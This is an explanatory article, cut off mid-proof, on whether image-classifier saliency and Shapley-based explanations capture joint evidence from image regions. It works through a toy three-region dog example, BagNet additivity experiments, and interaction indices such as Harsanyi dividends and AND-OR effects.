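# Joint evidence from image regions in classifiers, and whether part-based explanations can capture it

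## How image regions can count together, and what a saliency map shows

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns a score for every class on a fixed list, such as "dog", "tennis ball" or "car wheel". A training procedure adjusts millions of numbers inside the program until its scores fit a large collection of labelled photographs, so there are no hand-written rules to explain why it classified a particular picture as a dog. The usual tool for explaining such a decision is a saliency map, a picture that gives each pixel or region one number for its importance to the decision. Here, a region is any piece of the image treated as one unit, whether a square patch, a superpixel (a cluster of similar neighbouring pixels) or a named part such as an ear.

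Giving each region one number makes sense if each region adds its own share to the score. It may not be enough if the classifier returns "dog" because ears, nose and eyes appear together, and would return something else for any of them alone. Researchers disagree about how much real classifiers depend on such combinations and about how to show them.

### From pixels to class scores

The standard design is the convolutional network. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) describe a simple early example in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. Their network takes a colour image 224 pixels square. The first layer slides 96 filters across it, each a 7-by-7 grid of learned weights. At every position a filter multiplies the pixels by its weights and adds up the products, so its output is a map of where one simple pattern occurs. A rectifier, relu(x) = max(x, 0), then sets negative values to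 zero, and max pooling shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood. Each of the next four layers slides its own filters over the previous layer's maps, and the last few layers combine the results into one number per class. The patterns become more elaborate in later layers. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and colour edges at the second layer, textures such as mesh at the third, dog faces and birds' legs at the fourth, and whole dogs and keyboards at the fifth.

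A unit deep in the network can bring distant regions together because its receptive field, the area of the image that can influence it, grows from layer to layer. For a network with a single path from input to output, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the width as

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

where the sum runs over the layers, kₗ is the filter width in layer l, and each s is the step by which an earlier layer moves its filter. Two layers of 3-pixel filters that move one pixel at a time have a receptive field 5 pixels wide; if the first layer moves two pixels at a time, the width is 7. Deep stacks reach 195 pixels (AlexNet), 212 (VGG-16) and 483 (ResNet-50), and in the newest networks on the authors' 2019 list the field usually covers the entire picture. Pixels near its centre carry more weight, so a wide field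 does not prove that a unit draws on everything inside it. It does mean that the ears and the nose can meet in one unit.

The raw score for a class c is its logit, S_c. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of class c is exp(S_c) divided by the sum of exp(S) over all classes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the logit when they generated images typical of a class, because a method can raise the probability of a class merely by lowering the scores of the others. Logits are also better for studying how regions combine. Suppose the only other class is "cat", its logit stays at 0, and the dog logit starts at 0 and rises by 3 with each of three dog regions. As the regions are added, the probability of "dog" goes from 0.50 to 0.95, then 0.998, then 0.9999. The first region adds 45 percentage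 points and the third about 0.2, although each raises the logit by the same amount. Measuring in probabilities would therefore show a dependence between regions that comes only from the softmax.

### Masked scores

Researchers measure what a region contributes by covering parts of the picture and seeing how the logit changes. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) defines this formally. N is the set of all regions, and S is any selection from it. The classifier is run on a picture that keeps the regions in S and replaces the rest with a fixed baseline. The resulting logit for the chosen class is the masked score, v(S). The class stays the same even if the classifier would label the masked picture differently. The baseline can be grey, black, a blurred copy of the picture or generated filler, and the choice affects the scores. Researchers also disagree about whether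 masked pictures are a fair test.

The contribution of region i to a selection S that lacks it is the difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The evidence from region i is additive if this difference is the same for every S, and joint if it depends on which other regions are visible. When the evidence from every region is additive, the masked score is a starting value plus a fixed amount for each visible region. Filters alone can produce only additive evidence, because they multiply inputs by fixed weights and add the results. Joint evidence requires one of the other operations, such as the rectifier or max pooling, and a deep network contains many of them.

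Nagarajan and colleagues give an example of this. They put a red marker on every dog picture in a training set, on some of the cat pictures and on none of the bird pictures. The marker can then make the classifier less likely to label a cat picture "cat", but the strength of this effect depends on how much of the cat is visible. The marker's average contribution to the score fell almost linearly as more of the genuine image appeared. They report the same decline for distracting features in photographs from Salient ImageNet.

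### What the main kinds of map compute

Gradient maps come from Simonyan and colleagues. If the class score were a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight would give that pixel's importance. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but near a given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by one, with the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel as the weights. A single backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives, and the map shows their absolute values, taking the largest of the three colour channels. The derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, which can differ greatly from the effect of removal. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that a feature may change the prediction a great deal and still have a gradient near zero, because the score is flat around the image. Integrated gradients,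 a popular remedy, adds up the derivatives along a straight path from a baseline image to the real one. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, explains that the resulting pixel values sum to the difference between the two images' scores.

Occlusion maps need no derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over an image and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position of the square. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball". The procedure runs the network hundreds of times per image, as Bau notes. In the notation above, an occlusion map records v(N) − v(N without i) for each patch i, which is the patch's contribution in only one context, when everything else is visible.

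Class activation maps read the score off the last convolutional layer. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, removed the fully connected layers from several networks, so that the class score became a weighted sum of the final feature maps, each totalled over all its positions. Exchanging the order of the two sums gives

S_c = Σ M_c(x, y), with M_c(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y)

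Here fₖ(x, y) is the value of feature map k at position (x, y), wₖ is its weight for class c, and M_c, stretched to the size of the picture, is the saliency map. *Grad-CAM* (2016) extends the idea to many other convolutional networks by taking the weights from the gradient of the class logit. The formula is an exact sum over positions, typically a grid of 14 by 14, but this does not prove that the contributions of image regions add up. Each position's receptive field may contain the whole dog, so the value at the nose can be high because the ears are there too.

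These maps are good at finding objects. In the ImageNet localisation test, which requires a box around the object as well as its name, Zhou and colleagues reached a top-5 error of 37.1% with class activation maps, and Simonyan and colleagues reached 46.4% with gradient maps, although neither group had trained on boxes. But a map can locate the dog accurately without showing how the classifier combined evidence from its parts.

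Shapley-based maps take the combination into account from the start. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, is a region's average contribution over all orders in which the regions could be revealed. For n regions this comes to

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

with the sum over all selections S that lack region i. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it a standard method for explaining predictions under the name SHAP. They consider explanations of the form "a constant plus one number for each visible region" and prove that only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The numbers must add up to the actual score, an absent region must get zero, and a region's number must not fall when the model changes so that the region contributes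 at least as much as before in every context. They also show that one obtains the same numbers by fitting a weighted linear regression to the masked scores. A Shapley map is therefore the best additive approximation, under a particular weighting, to whatever the classifier does, additive or not. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) sets it apart from one-region occlusion and local gradients because it explicitly allows a region to matter differently depending on which others are present. That is true of the calculation. The average at the end of it is another matter.

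### A dog with three regions

Suppose a picture of a dog has only three regions: ears, nose and eyes. Its dog score is 9 when all three are visible and 0 when none are. Four simple rules fit both scores. Under SUM, each visible region adds 3. Under ALL, the score is 9 if all three regions are visible and 0 otherwise. Under ANY ONE, it is 9 if at least one region is visible, and under ANY TWO, it is 9 if at least two are.

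| Rule | v: none visible | v: any one visible | v: any two visible | v: all visible | Gain from showing one region alone | Loss from hiding one region | Shapley value of each region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUM | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| ALL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| ANY ONE | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| ANY TWO | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A network can compute each of these rules with at most two rectifiers. If t is the number of visible regions, SUM is 3t, ALL is 9·relu(t − 2), ANY ONE is 9 − 9·relu(1 − t), and ANY TWO is 9·relu(t − 1) − 9·relu(t − 2).

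The last column averages each region's contribution over the six orders in which three regions can appear. Under SUM, every region adds 3 in every order. Under ALL, the whole 9 goes to the region that comes last, and each region comes last in two of the six orders, so its average is 18/6 = 3. Under ANY ONE, the 9 goes to the region that comes first, and under ANY TWO, to the region that comes second, so the average is again 3. The four Shapley maps are therefore identical, and a reader who sees an evenly coloured dog cannot tell whether the classifier would still work without two of the regions or fail without one.

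Any method, not just the Shapley formula, returns 3, 3, 3 for all four rules if it meets two of the conditions that Sarpong and Commey list: the values must add up to the full score, and interchangeable regions must get equal values. Regrouping the terms of the Shapley formula shows that the masked scores enter only as differences between the score for a selection and the score for its complement. Raising the score for the ears alone and the score for nose plus eyes by the same amount therefore changes no Shapley value. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses this property to simplify estimation, fitting only the odd component of v, which is the part that changes sign when a selection and its complement trade places.

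The even split is arguably fair, and people seem to find it so. Lundberg and Lee told 52 participants a story close to ANY ONE, in which three men earn money according to the best score any of them achieves. The men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and receive $5. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0, and the participants' most common division of the credit matched SHAP much better than it matched the rival methods. But the group would still have earned $5 without the second man, so his share of 2 is a reasonable measure of the credit he deserves but a misleading estimate of what the group would lose without him. The mismatch is starker in another story from the same study, where a sickness score is 5 if a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 with neither. When both are present, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1, although adding a symptom never changes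 a patient's score by 1. The value is the average of a rise of 5 when the symptom arrives first and a fall of 3 when it arrives second.

Simpler tests do separate some of the rules. Hiding one region, as an occlusion map does, lowers the score by 3 under SUM, 9 under ALL, and 0 under both ANY ONE and ANY TWO, so it cannot distinguish the last two. With the rectifier formulas above, the gradient with respect to a region's visibility, taken with the full picture shown, gives the same four numbers. Showing one region alone raises the score by 3 under SUM, 9 under ANY ONE, and 0 under both ALL and ANY TWO, so it cannot distinguish those last two. Together, the two tests distinguish all four rules. Under ANY TWO, however, both tests return zero for every region, as they would for an irrelevant patch of grass, and only the full score of 9 shows that the tests have missed some evidence.

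Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, builds a method on this pair of tests for tabular data such as insurance records and house prices. Oh compares what a feature does when all other features come from a randomly drawn background case with what it does when they come from the case at hand. The comparison gives each feature a label, such as "amplified" if the context strengthens its effect or "redundant" if the other features can largely replace it. On real datasets, 45–57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels. So the collision in the dog example also occurs outside symmetrical toy examples, at least for tabular models. Those tables had few columns compared with the number of inputs in an image, though.

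### From three regions to forty-nine

The two tests work on the three-region dog only because it has so few regions. Three regions allow eight selections: none, three single regions, three pairs and the whole. Showing one region at a time measures the singles and hiding one at a time measures the pairs, so together the two tests cover every selection.

A 7-by-7 grid, the resolution of the last feature maps in the original GoogLeNet, divides the picture into 49 regions. There are 2⁴⁹ possible selections of visible regions, about 563 trillion. Showing only one region or hiding only one, together with the empty and full pictures, covers exactly 100 of them. Suppose a classifier outputs 9 when at least k regions are visible and 0 otherwise. For every k from 2 to 48, showing one region alone adds nothing, hiding one from the full picture doesn't lower the output, and each region's Shapley value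 is 9/49. All three measures therefore give the same results for 47 different classifiers, from one that requires two visible regions to one that requires 48.

If the regions were interchangeable, measuring one selection of each size, 50 scores in all, would be enough to find k. But real regions have unequal weight. A patch with an eye in it counts for more than a patch of lawn, two ears may count for little more than one, and an ear may count only if a face is also visible. Two selections of the same size can then have quite different scores, so in principle each of the 2⁴⁹ selections has to be measured. At a thousand masked pictures a second, that would take nearly 18,000 years.

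Exact Shapley values also take too much computation when there are many regions. Sarpong and Commey call them generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, and *ShapBPT* (2026) classes the computation as at least #P-hard, which means no efficient method is known. In practice, people estimate the values. Some average each region's contributions over random orders of the regions, which gives an estimate whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders. Others fit Lundberg and Lee's regression to a sample of masks or, as in *ShapBPT*, work with nested groups of pixels. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain images of handwritten digits. These methods reduce the computation but leave the average ambiguous, since even a perfect estimate of 3, 3, 3 is compatible with all four rules.

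A more modest plan is to examine only small groups of regions. Forty-nine regions form 1,176 pairs and 18,424 triples, which is few enough to compute, and several formulas can score the interaction within each group. The plan works if real classifiers combine their evidence mostly in twos and threes. It fails if the decisive combinations involve ten regions at a time, and it is unnecessary if the true rule is so close to SUM that an ordinary map loses almost nothing. All of these cases are possible for a network with rectifiers, so arithmetic is not enough to determine which one holds. The disagreement is about whether the combination of regions in trained classifiers on real photographs is weak enough to ignore, and if not, what form of explanation shows it.

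## The case that evidence adds up patch by patch

The simplest possibility is that the true rule is close to SUM. The best-known support for this view comes from Brendel and Bethge (2019), *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, who built a classifier that can combine patches only by adding. It scores each small patch of a photograph independently and averages the scores, yet it recognises objects better than AlexNet, a landmark deep network of 2012. They also argued that ordinary networks work at least partly in the same way. This is harder to establish, because a network can resemble an additive one in many respects without being additive.

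### A network that can only add

The design revives the idea behind bag-of-features models, the most successful systems for large-scale recognition before deep learning. Their name comes from the practice of describing a document by its word counts, ignoring word order. Such a system grouped small image fragments into clusters called visual words, counted each visual word in a picture, and passed the counts to a classifier. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, these systems placed the correct class among their five highest-scoring classes for up to 75% of pictures (top-5 accuracy). If the classifier is linear, each additional occurrence of a visual word changes a class's score by the same amount, whatever else is in the picture.

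Brendel and Bethge's version, called BagNet, drops the visual words and learns its features with a deep network. They started from ResNet-50 and replaced many of its 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters. In the receptive-field formula given earlier, a filter of width 1 contributes (1 − 1) = 0, so these layers don't widen the field. Units in the top layer respond to a window 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version, in a picture 224 pixels wide. The receptive field of the ordinary ResNet-50 is 483 pixels wide. BagNet computes 2,048 features for each window, and a linear classifier uses them to score the window's evidence for each class. The average of a class's scores over all windows is its logit.

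The values for one class, arranged by position, form a heatmap whose average is exactly the logit. This follows from swapping the order of the sums, as in class activation maps. The heatmap requires no approximation or choice of baseline, and each value depends only on its own window.

Only the last of these properties is unusual. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) points out that the sum is exact for every classifier that averages its final features and applies a linear layer, but that in most such networks the features at one position already contain information from elsewhere. Karjauv tested this with Swin and MaxViT, which use self-attention, so the features at each position draw on those at other positions. On ordinary photographs, these networks assigned the correct class to at least one background position in about 90% of cases. When Karjauv covered the object, the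 figure fell to 36–38%, so much of the "background" evidence had come from the object. In a ResNet-50 the drop was much smaller, from 34.5% to 28.7%.

The same problem affects newer designs presented as a sum over patches. In *SAP-ViT*, Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026) classify medical images with a network whose logit is an exact sum of one term per patch, but self-attention mixes information between patches before the sum. They warn against reading a term as a description of its own patch, and they train a second model to estimate which parts of the image supplied the information. BagNet doesn't need this step because its narrow windows rule out such mixing.

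BagNet's heatmap shows exactly where evidence enters the sum, but it doesn't explain how the network combines pixels inside a window through many layers of rectifiers. The heatmap's values also differ from the effects of masking. Covering a patch with grey replaces its evidence with whatever evidence the network assigns to a grey patch, which need not be zero. Because the windows overlap, covering one small region also changes several terms of the sum at once.

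Brendel and Bethge point out that, because a linear bag-of-features model adds up evidence, a picture of only five unconnected wheels would carry more evidence for "bike" than a regular photograph of a bicycle. Suppose each wheel contributes 3, the frame 2 and the saddle 1. The complete bicycle then scores 9 and the five loose wheels score 15. A person would want to see the wheels attached to something, but the sum has no term for how the parts are connected.

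### How far addition gets

BagNet reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet with 33-pixel windows. With 17-pixel windows it reached 80.5%, which matched AlexNet. It did this without relating one window to another, even though a 17-pixel window covers only about 0.6% of the picture's area.

The BagNets score lower on the stricter top-1 measure, which counts only the highest-scoring class. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) lists their top-1 accuracies as 41%, 55% and 61% for the 9-, 17- and 33-pixel versions. The ResNet-50 in Karjauv's comparison reached 80.3% top-1 and 95.1% top-5. It probably benefited from a better training recipe, so BagNet-33's narrow windows may not account for the whole 19-point gap in top-1 accuracy. Still, BagNet-33 makes about two and a half times as many top-5 errors as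 the ResNet-50.

The heatmaps show how small patches can be enough to recognise an object. BagNet often identifies a tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. It identifies book jackets mainly by their lettering, so it confuses them with printed T-shirts and websites. In one photograph, it mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because pieces of green cucumber had apple-like edges. The strength of the evidence in each window matters little, so the network is roughly counting the windows that look like the class. When Brendel and Bethge replaced every value in BagNet-33's heatmaps with 0 or 1, depending on whether it exceeded a threshold, top-5 accuracy for some thresholds stayed within 3–4 percentage points of the original.

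Some medical tasks suit this approach even better. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) cut chest X-rays into an 8-by-8 grid of patches, ran the same network on each patch, and averaged the logits. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random image with a given finding above a random image without it. Averaged over ten findings, the patch version scored 0.907, and the same network applied to the whole image scored 0.908. Over all fourteen labels, the scores were 0.902 and 0.911, and pneumonia was the clear exception to this close match. Because the patches don't overlap, each pixel belongs to exactly one term of the sum.

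One of the ten findings was an enlarged heart, which Wienholt and colleagues describe as dependent on the context of the whole chest. Yet a classifier that never compares the heart with the chest did about as well as one that can. Presumably the enlargement leaves local traces, such as a heart border where a patch would normally show lung. Similarly, in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020), BagNet-33 reached close to 90% accuracy at detecting closed contours, even though the task seems to require following a line around the image. High accuracy from an additive classifier therefore shows that local clues are sufficient for a particular dataset, but not that a classifier with a wider view uses only those clues.

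Adding up evidence from patches works less well when the relevant pattern is larger than a patch. In *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, Djoumessi, Ofosu Mensah and Berens (2025) found that BagNet-33 matched ResNet-50 at grading diabetic retinopathy from retinal photographs, with accuracies of 0.859 and 0.857. At grading macular degeneration, where the lesions can be larger, BagNet-33 scored 0.745 against ResNet-50's 0.782. Adding self-attention to BagNet's features raised its score to 0.768, but the windows were then no longer strictly independent. Wienholt and colleagues likewise saw a slightly larger gap on everyday scenes with several objects, and better results for pneumonia with larger patches. They also note that their design can't capture pulmonary congestion, because it often involves both an enlarged heart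 and infiltrates in both lungs, and no patch contains all of these.

### From BagNets to ordinary networks

To argue that standard networks behave like BagNets, Brendel and Bethge compared BagNets with VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, and with several deeper ones. The logits of BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33 correlated with those of VGG-16 at 0.70, 0.79 and 0.88 respectively. The networks also tended to have high error rates on the same classes. But two classifiers trained on the same labels should agree on most pictures however they reach their answers. Brendel and Bethge regard the correlation as only a first hint.

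A more specific test masked the 100 patches that a heatmap ranked highest, each 8 pixels square and together about 13% of the image, and measured the average probability of the leading class. Masking with BagNet-17's heatmap lowered the probability in ResNet-50 to 0.263, while the best of four explanation methods with full access to ResNet-50 lowered it only to 0.379. In VGG-16, the corresponding figures were 0.151 and 0.162. A separate network with tiny windows was therefore better at locating the areas that ordinary networks rely on than methods that inspected those networks directly. This is good evidence that the networks use similar image parts, but it doesn't show whether they add up the evidence from those parts.

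Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16 on scrambled pictures that keep local patterns but lose the overall layout. They made these with a texture-synthesis algorithm, which measures how strongly pairs of a network's feature maps are active at the same positions, adds up these measurements over the whole picture, and generates a new picture with the same totals. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on these texturised images, although people find many of them very hard to recognise. The procedure does not work for ResNet or DenseNet architectures, so the result provides little evidence about them.

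Scrambling also tests whether order matters, which is separate from whether evidence adds up. A classifier that requires ears, nose and eyes to be present, but accepts them anywhere in the picture, follows the ALL rule, yet scrambling would not affect it. Conversely, if each region contributed a fixed amount that depended on its position, rearranging the picture would change the score even though the evidence was perfectly additive. Brendel and Bethge note that independence between parts requires a *linear* classifier on top of the bag, so VGG-16's tolerance of scrambling is compatible with strongly joint evidence.

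More recent scrambling experiments have the same limitation, and their tiles can also be too small to keep most patches intact. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cut pictures into square tiles and shuffled them. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 83% of its original accuracy with a 3-by-3 grid but only 28% with a 6-by-6 grid, while several newer networks kept 60–76% with the finer grid. They conclude that the older network depends on local shape more than on texture. The drop to 28% doesn't rule out a bag of patches, because shuffling such small tiles would also alter nearly every term in BagNet-33's sum. The finer tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so only about 3% of the 33-pixel windows in a picture fit entirely inside one, compared with about 44% for the coarser grid.

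Doshi and colleagues avoided damaging the picture by generating pairs of images from the same 16 square pieces, arranged as a wolf in one image, for example, and an elephant in the other. A network scores on a pair only if it recognises both images. BagNets got 1.4–5.5% of the pairs right, where chance is about 1%, and ResNet-50 got 16.7%. The best networks reached about 78%, so adding up evidence from small patches can't fully describe how they classify images. But a network that can use the arrangement of parts in these specially generated paintings, where nothing else separates the two classes, may still depend mostly on local clues in ordinary photographs.

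### The additivity test

Brendel and Bethge also tested addition directly. If M is a set of well-separated patches, an additive classifier must satisfy

v(N) − v(N without M) = Σ [ v(N) − v(N without i) ]

with the sum over the patches i in M. The left side is the loss from covering all the patches together, and the right side is the total of the losses from covering them one at a time. For a BagNet the two sides are equal whenever the gaps between the patches exceed its window width, because no window then touches two of them.

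To apply the test to other networks, they divided each picture into a grid of squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour. This covers about a quarter of the picture and leaves a gap one square wide between neighbouring masks. They measured additivity as the correlation between the two sides of the equation, and repeated this for squares of different sizes. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than about 30 pixels apart, although its receptive field is 212 pixels wide and its top units could have combined much more distant regions.

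The correlation is a weak measure of additivity because it ignores scale. For the three-region dog under ALL, covering either the ears or the eyes loses the whole score of 9, so the separate losses add up to 18, but covering both also loses 9. If the full scores in three photographs are 6, 9 and 12, the joint losses are 6, 9 and 12, and the summed losses are 12, 18 and 24. The correlation is 1, even though each joint loss is only half the sum and no region adds to the score without the others. A test of additivity would have to check that the joint and summed losses are equal, not just that the points lie on a straight line.

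Even exact equality would not prove that evidence adds up patch by patch. Under ANY ONE, covering the ears, the eyes or both changes nothing as long as the nose is visible, so both sides of the equation are zero. The grid always leaves about three quarters of the picture uncovered, so redundant evidence can go unnoticed in the same way.

The distance between parts also limits this conclusion. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a small dog's eyes and nose may fall within a single 33-pixel window. The score for that window can then depend on all of them appearing together, even though BagNet still adds the scores across windows. Additive evidence from patches is therefore compatible with joint evidence from parts, and whether an explanation needs to show a combination depends partly on how large the dog appears. Some later classifiers address this by summing over learned groups of regions instead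 of fixed patches.

The test is more informative when a network fails it, because a perfectly additive network would produce a correlation of exactly 1 and any shortfall reveals some interaction between the masked squares. Brendel and Bethge found that these interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks. ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 also lost less confidence than VGG-16 when small patches were covered, which they take as a sign that deeper networks use larger spatial relationships. Their experiments therefore support the additive view better for VGG-16 than for the more accurate networks that followed it.

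## The case that networks encode interactions between regions

The additivity test can show that regions interact, but not which ones or what they do together. Quanshi Zhang's team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has developed the fullest method for finding out both. The team writes the score for a picture as a sum of effects, one for every group of regions, so "ears, nose and eyes together" gets its own number. These effects add up exactly to the score for any classifier. The team also makes the stronger claim that only a few of them are large in trained networks, which would make the sum short enough to read.

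### How two regions affect each other

Take two regions, i and j, and a selection S of other regions that are visible. The pairwise difference is

Δ(i, j, S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The interaction between regions i and j, when a set S of other regions is visible, equals the contribution of i when j is visible minus its contribution when j is hidden. A positive value means the two regions strengthen each other, and a negative value means one partly replaces the other. If the value is zero, their contributions add up.

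The difference can change with S, so researchers usually average it. The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens proposed in 1999, is

I(i, j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · Δ(i, j, S)

with the sum over all selections S that contain neither i nor j. These weights average the difference over all selections of one size, and then average the results over the sizes. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, keep the sizes apart. They call the number of other visible regions, m, the order of the interaction, and write I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) for the average difference over all selections of m regions. The index is the plain average of the orders from 0 to n − 2.

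For any pair in the three-region dog, only one other region remains, so there are two orders.

| Rule | Order 0: third region hidden | Order 1: third region visible | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUM | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ALL | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| ANY ONE | −9 | 0 | −4.5 |
| ANY TWO | 9 | −9 | 0 |

Unlike the Shapley value, the index separates ALL from ANY ONE. But it gives ANY TWO a value of zero, the same as SUM. Under ANY TWO, the ears and nose are both needed when the eyes are hidden, but either is enough when the eyes are visible. These two effects cancel in the average.

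The same thing happens with the 49-region picture and a classifier that outputs 9 when at least k regions are visible. The difference is 9 at order k − 2, −9 at order k − 1, and 0 at every other order. These values cancel, so the index is zero for every k from 2 to 48, even though we can determine k from the separate orders.

### An effect for every group

A pairwise index can't show that three regions matter only as a trio. For this, Zhang's team uses the Harsanyi dividend, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced into game theory in 1963. The dividend of a group is what remains of its effect on the score after subtracting the dividends of all its smaller subgroups. Written out in masked scores, it is

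D(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

with the sum over all selections T inside S, including the empty one. For a pair, this is the pairwise difference with nothing else visible. Adding up the dividends of every group that lies entirely inside a selection, together with the score of the fully covered picture, returns that selection's masked score. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) includes a proof that no other set of numbers does this for every selection.

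On the dog, the dividends of each single region, each pair and the triple are (3, 0, 0) for SUM and (0, 0, 9) for ALL, which describe the two rules exactly. For ANY TWO they are (0, 9, −18). With two regions visible, one pair is complete and the score is 9. With all three visible, the three pairs' dividends add up to 27, but the score is still 9, so the triple's dividend must be −18.

Dividends also explain why the averages lose information. Li and Zhang (2023) explain in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* that the Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its group. Under ANY TWO, each region receives half of each of its two pair dividends and a third of the triple's, which gives 9 − 6 = 3. The Shapley interaction index adds half of the triple's dividend to the pair's, which gives 9 − 9 = 0.

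Two later indices limit group size to keep the explanation short, and their numbers still add up to the full score, unlike those of the Shapley interaction index. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, criticise the earlier index for giving zero to every pair and −2 to the triple in the three-region majority function, which is ANY TWO with a score of 1. Their index leaves the dividends of groups below the size limit unchanged and shares the dividends of larger groups equally among the groups at the limit. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object that this favours the largest groups allowed. They instead choose the numbers that best fit all the masked scores under a particular weighting, which extends the regression behind SHAP from single regions to groups.

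With pairs as the limit, the dog gives these results:

| Rule | Dividends: single, pair, triple | Shapley-Taylor: single, pair | Faith-Shap: single, pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUM | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| ALL | 0, 0, 9 | 0, 3 | −1.5, 4.5 |
| ANY ONE | 9, −9, 9 | 9, −6 | 7.5, −4.5 |
| ANY TWO | 0, 9, −18 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 |

When interactions are limited to pairs, Shapley-Taylor gives the same values for ALL and ANY TWO, and Faith-Shap gives the same values for SUM and ANY TWO. Faith-Shap also gives each region a negative value under ALL, although no region ever lowers the score. The choice of index therefore determines which rules can't be distinguished. Allowing triples makes them distinguishable, because both indices then equal the dividends on this picture.

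### Rules that say "or"

Although ANY ONE is as simple a rule as ALL, its dividends are 9 for each single region, −9 for each pair and 9 for the triple. They add up correctly (27 − 27 + 9 = 9), but a reader who sees a triple with an effect of 9 might conclude that the classifier needs all three regions, when any one would do. With ten regions, the same rule has 1,023 dividends, each either 9 or −9.

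The dividend has this difficulty because it is an AND effect: a group counts only when all its members are visible. Li and Zhang's technical note adds a mirror image, the OR effect, which counts as soon as at least one member is visible:

O(S) = − Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(N without T)

with the sum again over all selections T inside S. In this form ANY ONE becomes (0, 0, 9), a single effect for the whole trio, while ALL becomes the awkward (9, −9, 9). A real network may contain rules of both kinds. Li and Zhang therefore split every masked score into two parts, describe one with AND effects and the other with OR effects, and search for the split that makes the total size of all the effects as small as possible.

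*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the result with the example of a dog. The nose, tongue and cheek form an AND group for the snout, and two spotty patches form an OR group because either is enough to show a speckled coat.

This treatment does not work for ANY TWO. The OR effects of ANY TWO are (0, 9, −18), the same as its dividends, so their sizes add up to 45 in either form. A mixed description also totals 45, with 9 for each single region, −9 for an AND group of all three, and −9 for an OR group of all three. No split has a smaller total, so the total gives no basis for choosing among these descriptions.

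The ambiguity also affects trained networks. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, ran the search twice on one language model and one sentence, changing only the search's starting point. The two lists of the 100 strongest interactions had only 21% in common. They propose looking for interactions that several networks trained on the same task share. This should make the lists more stable, but it leaves out interactions that appear in only one network. Such an interaction may be the actual reason for that network's mistake, and a person investigating the mistake would want to see it.

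### The claim that few groups matter

A list of up to 2ⁿ effects is useful only if most of them are negligible. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proves that the number of large dividends is limited under three assumptions. Let ū(m) be the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all selections S of m regions.

1. No group with more than M regions has any effect, for some M smaller than n.
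2. The average ū(m) never falls as more regions become visible.
3. It doesn't drop too sharply when regions disappear: ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)ᵖ · ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m, for some constant p. If p = 1, for example, half the regions keep at least half the score on average.

The proof starts from the chance that a random selection of m regions contains a particular group of k regions, which is C(m, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If Aₖ is the sum of all dividends for groups of k regions, then

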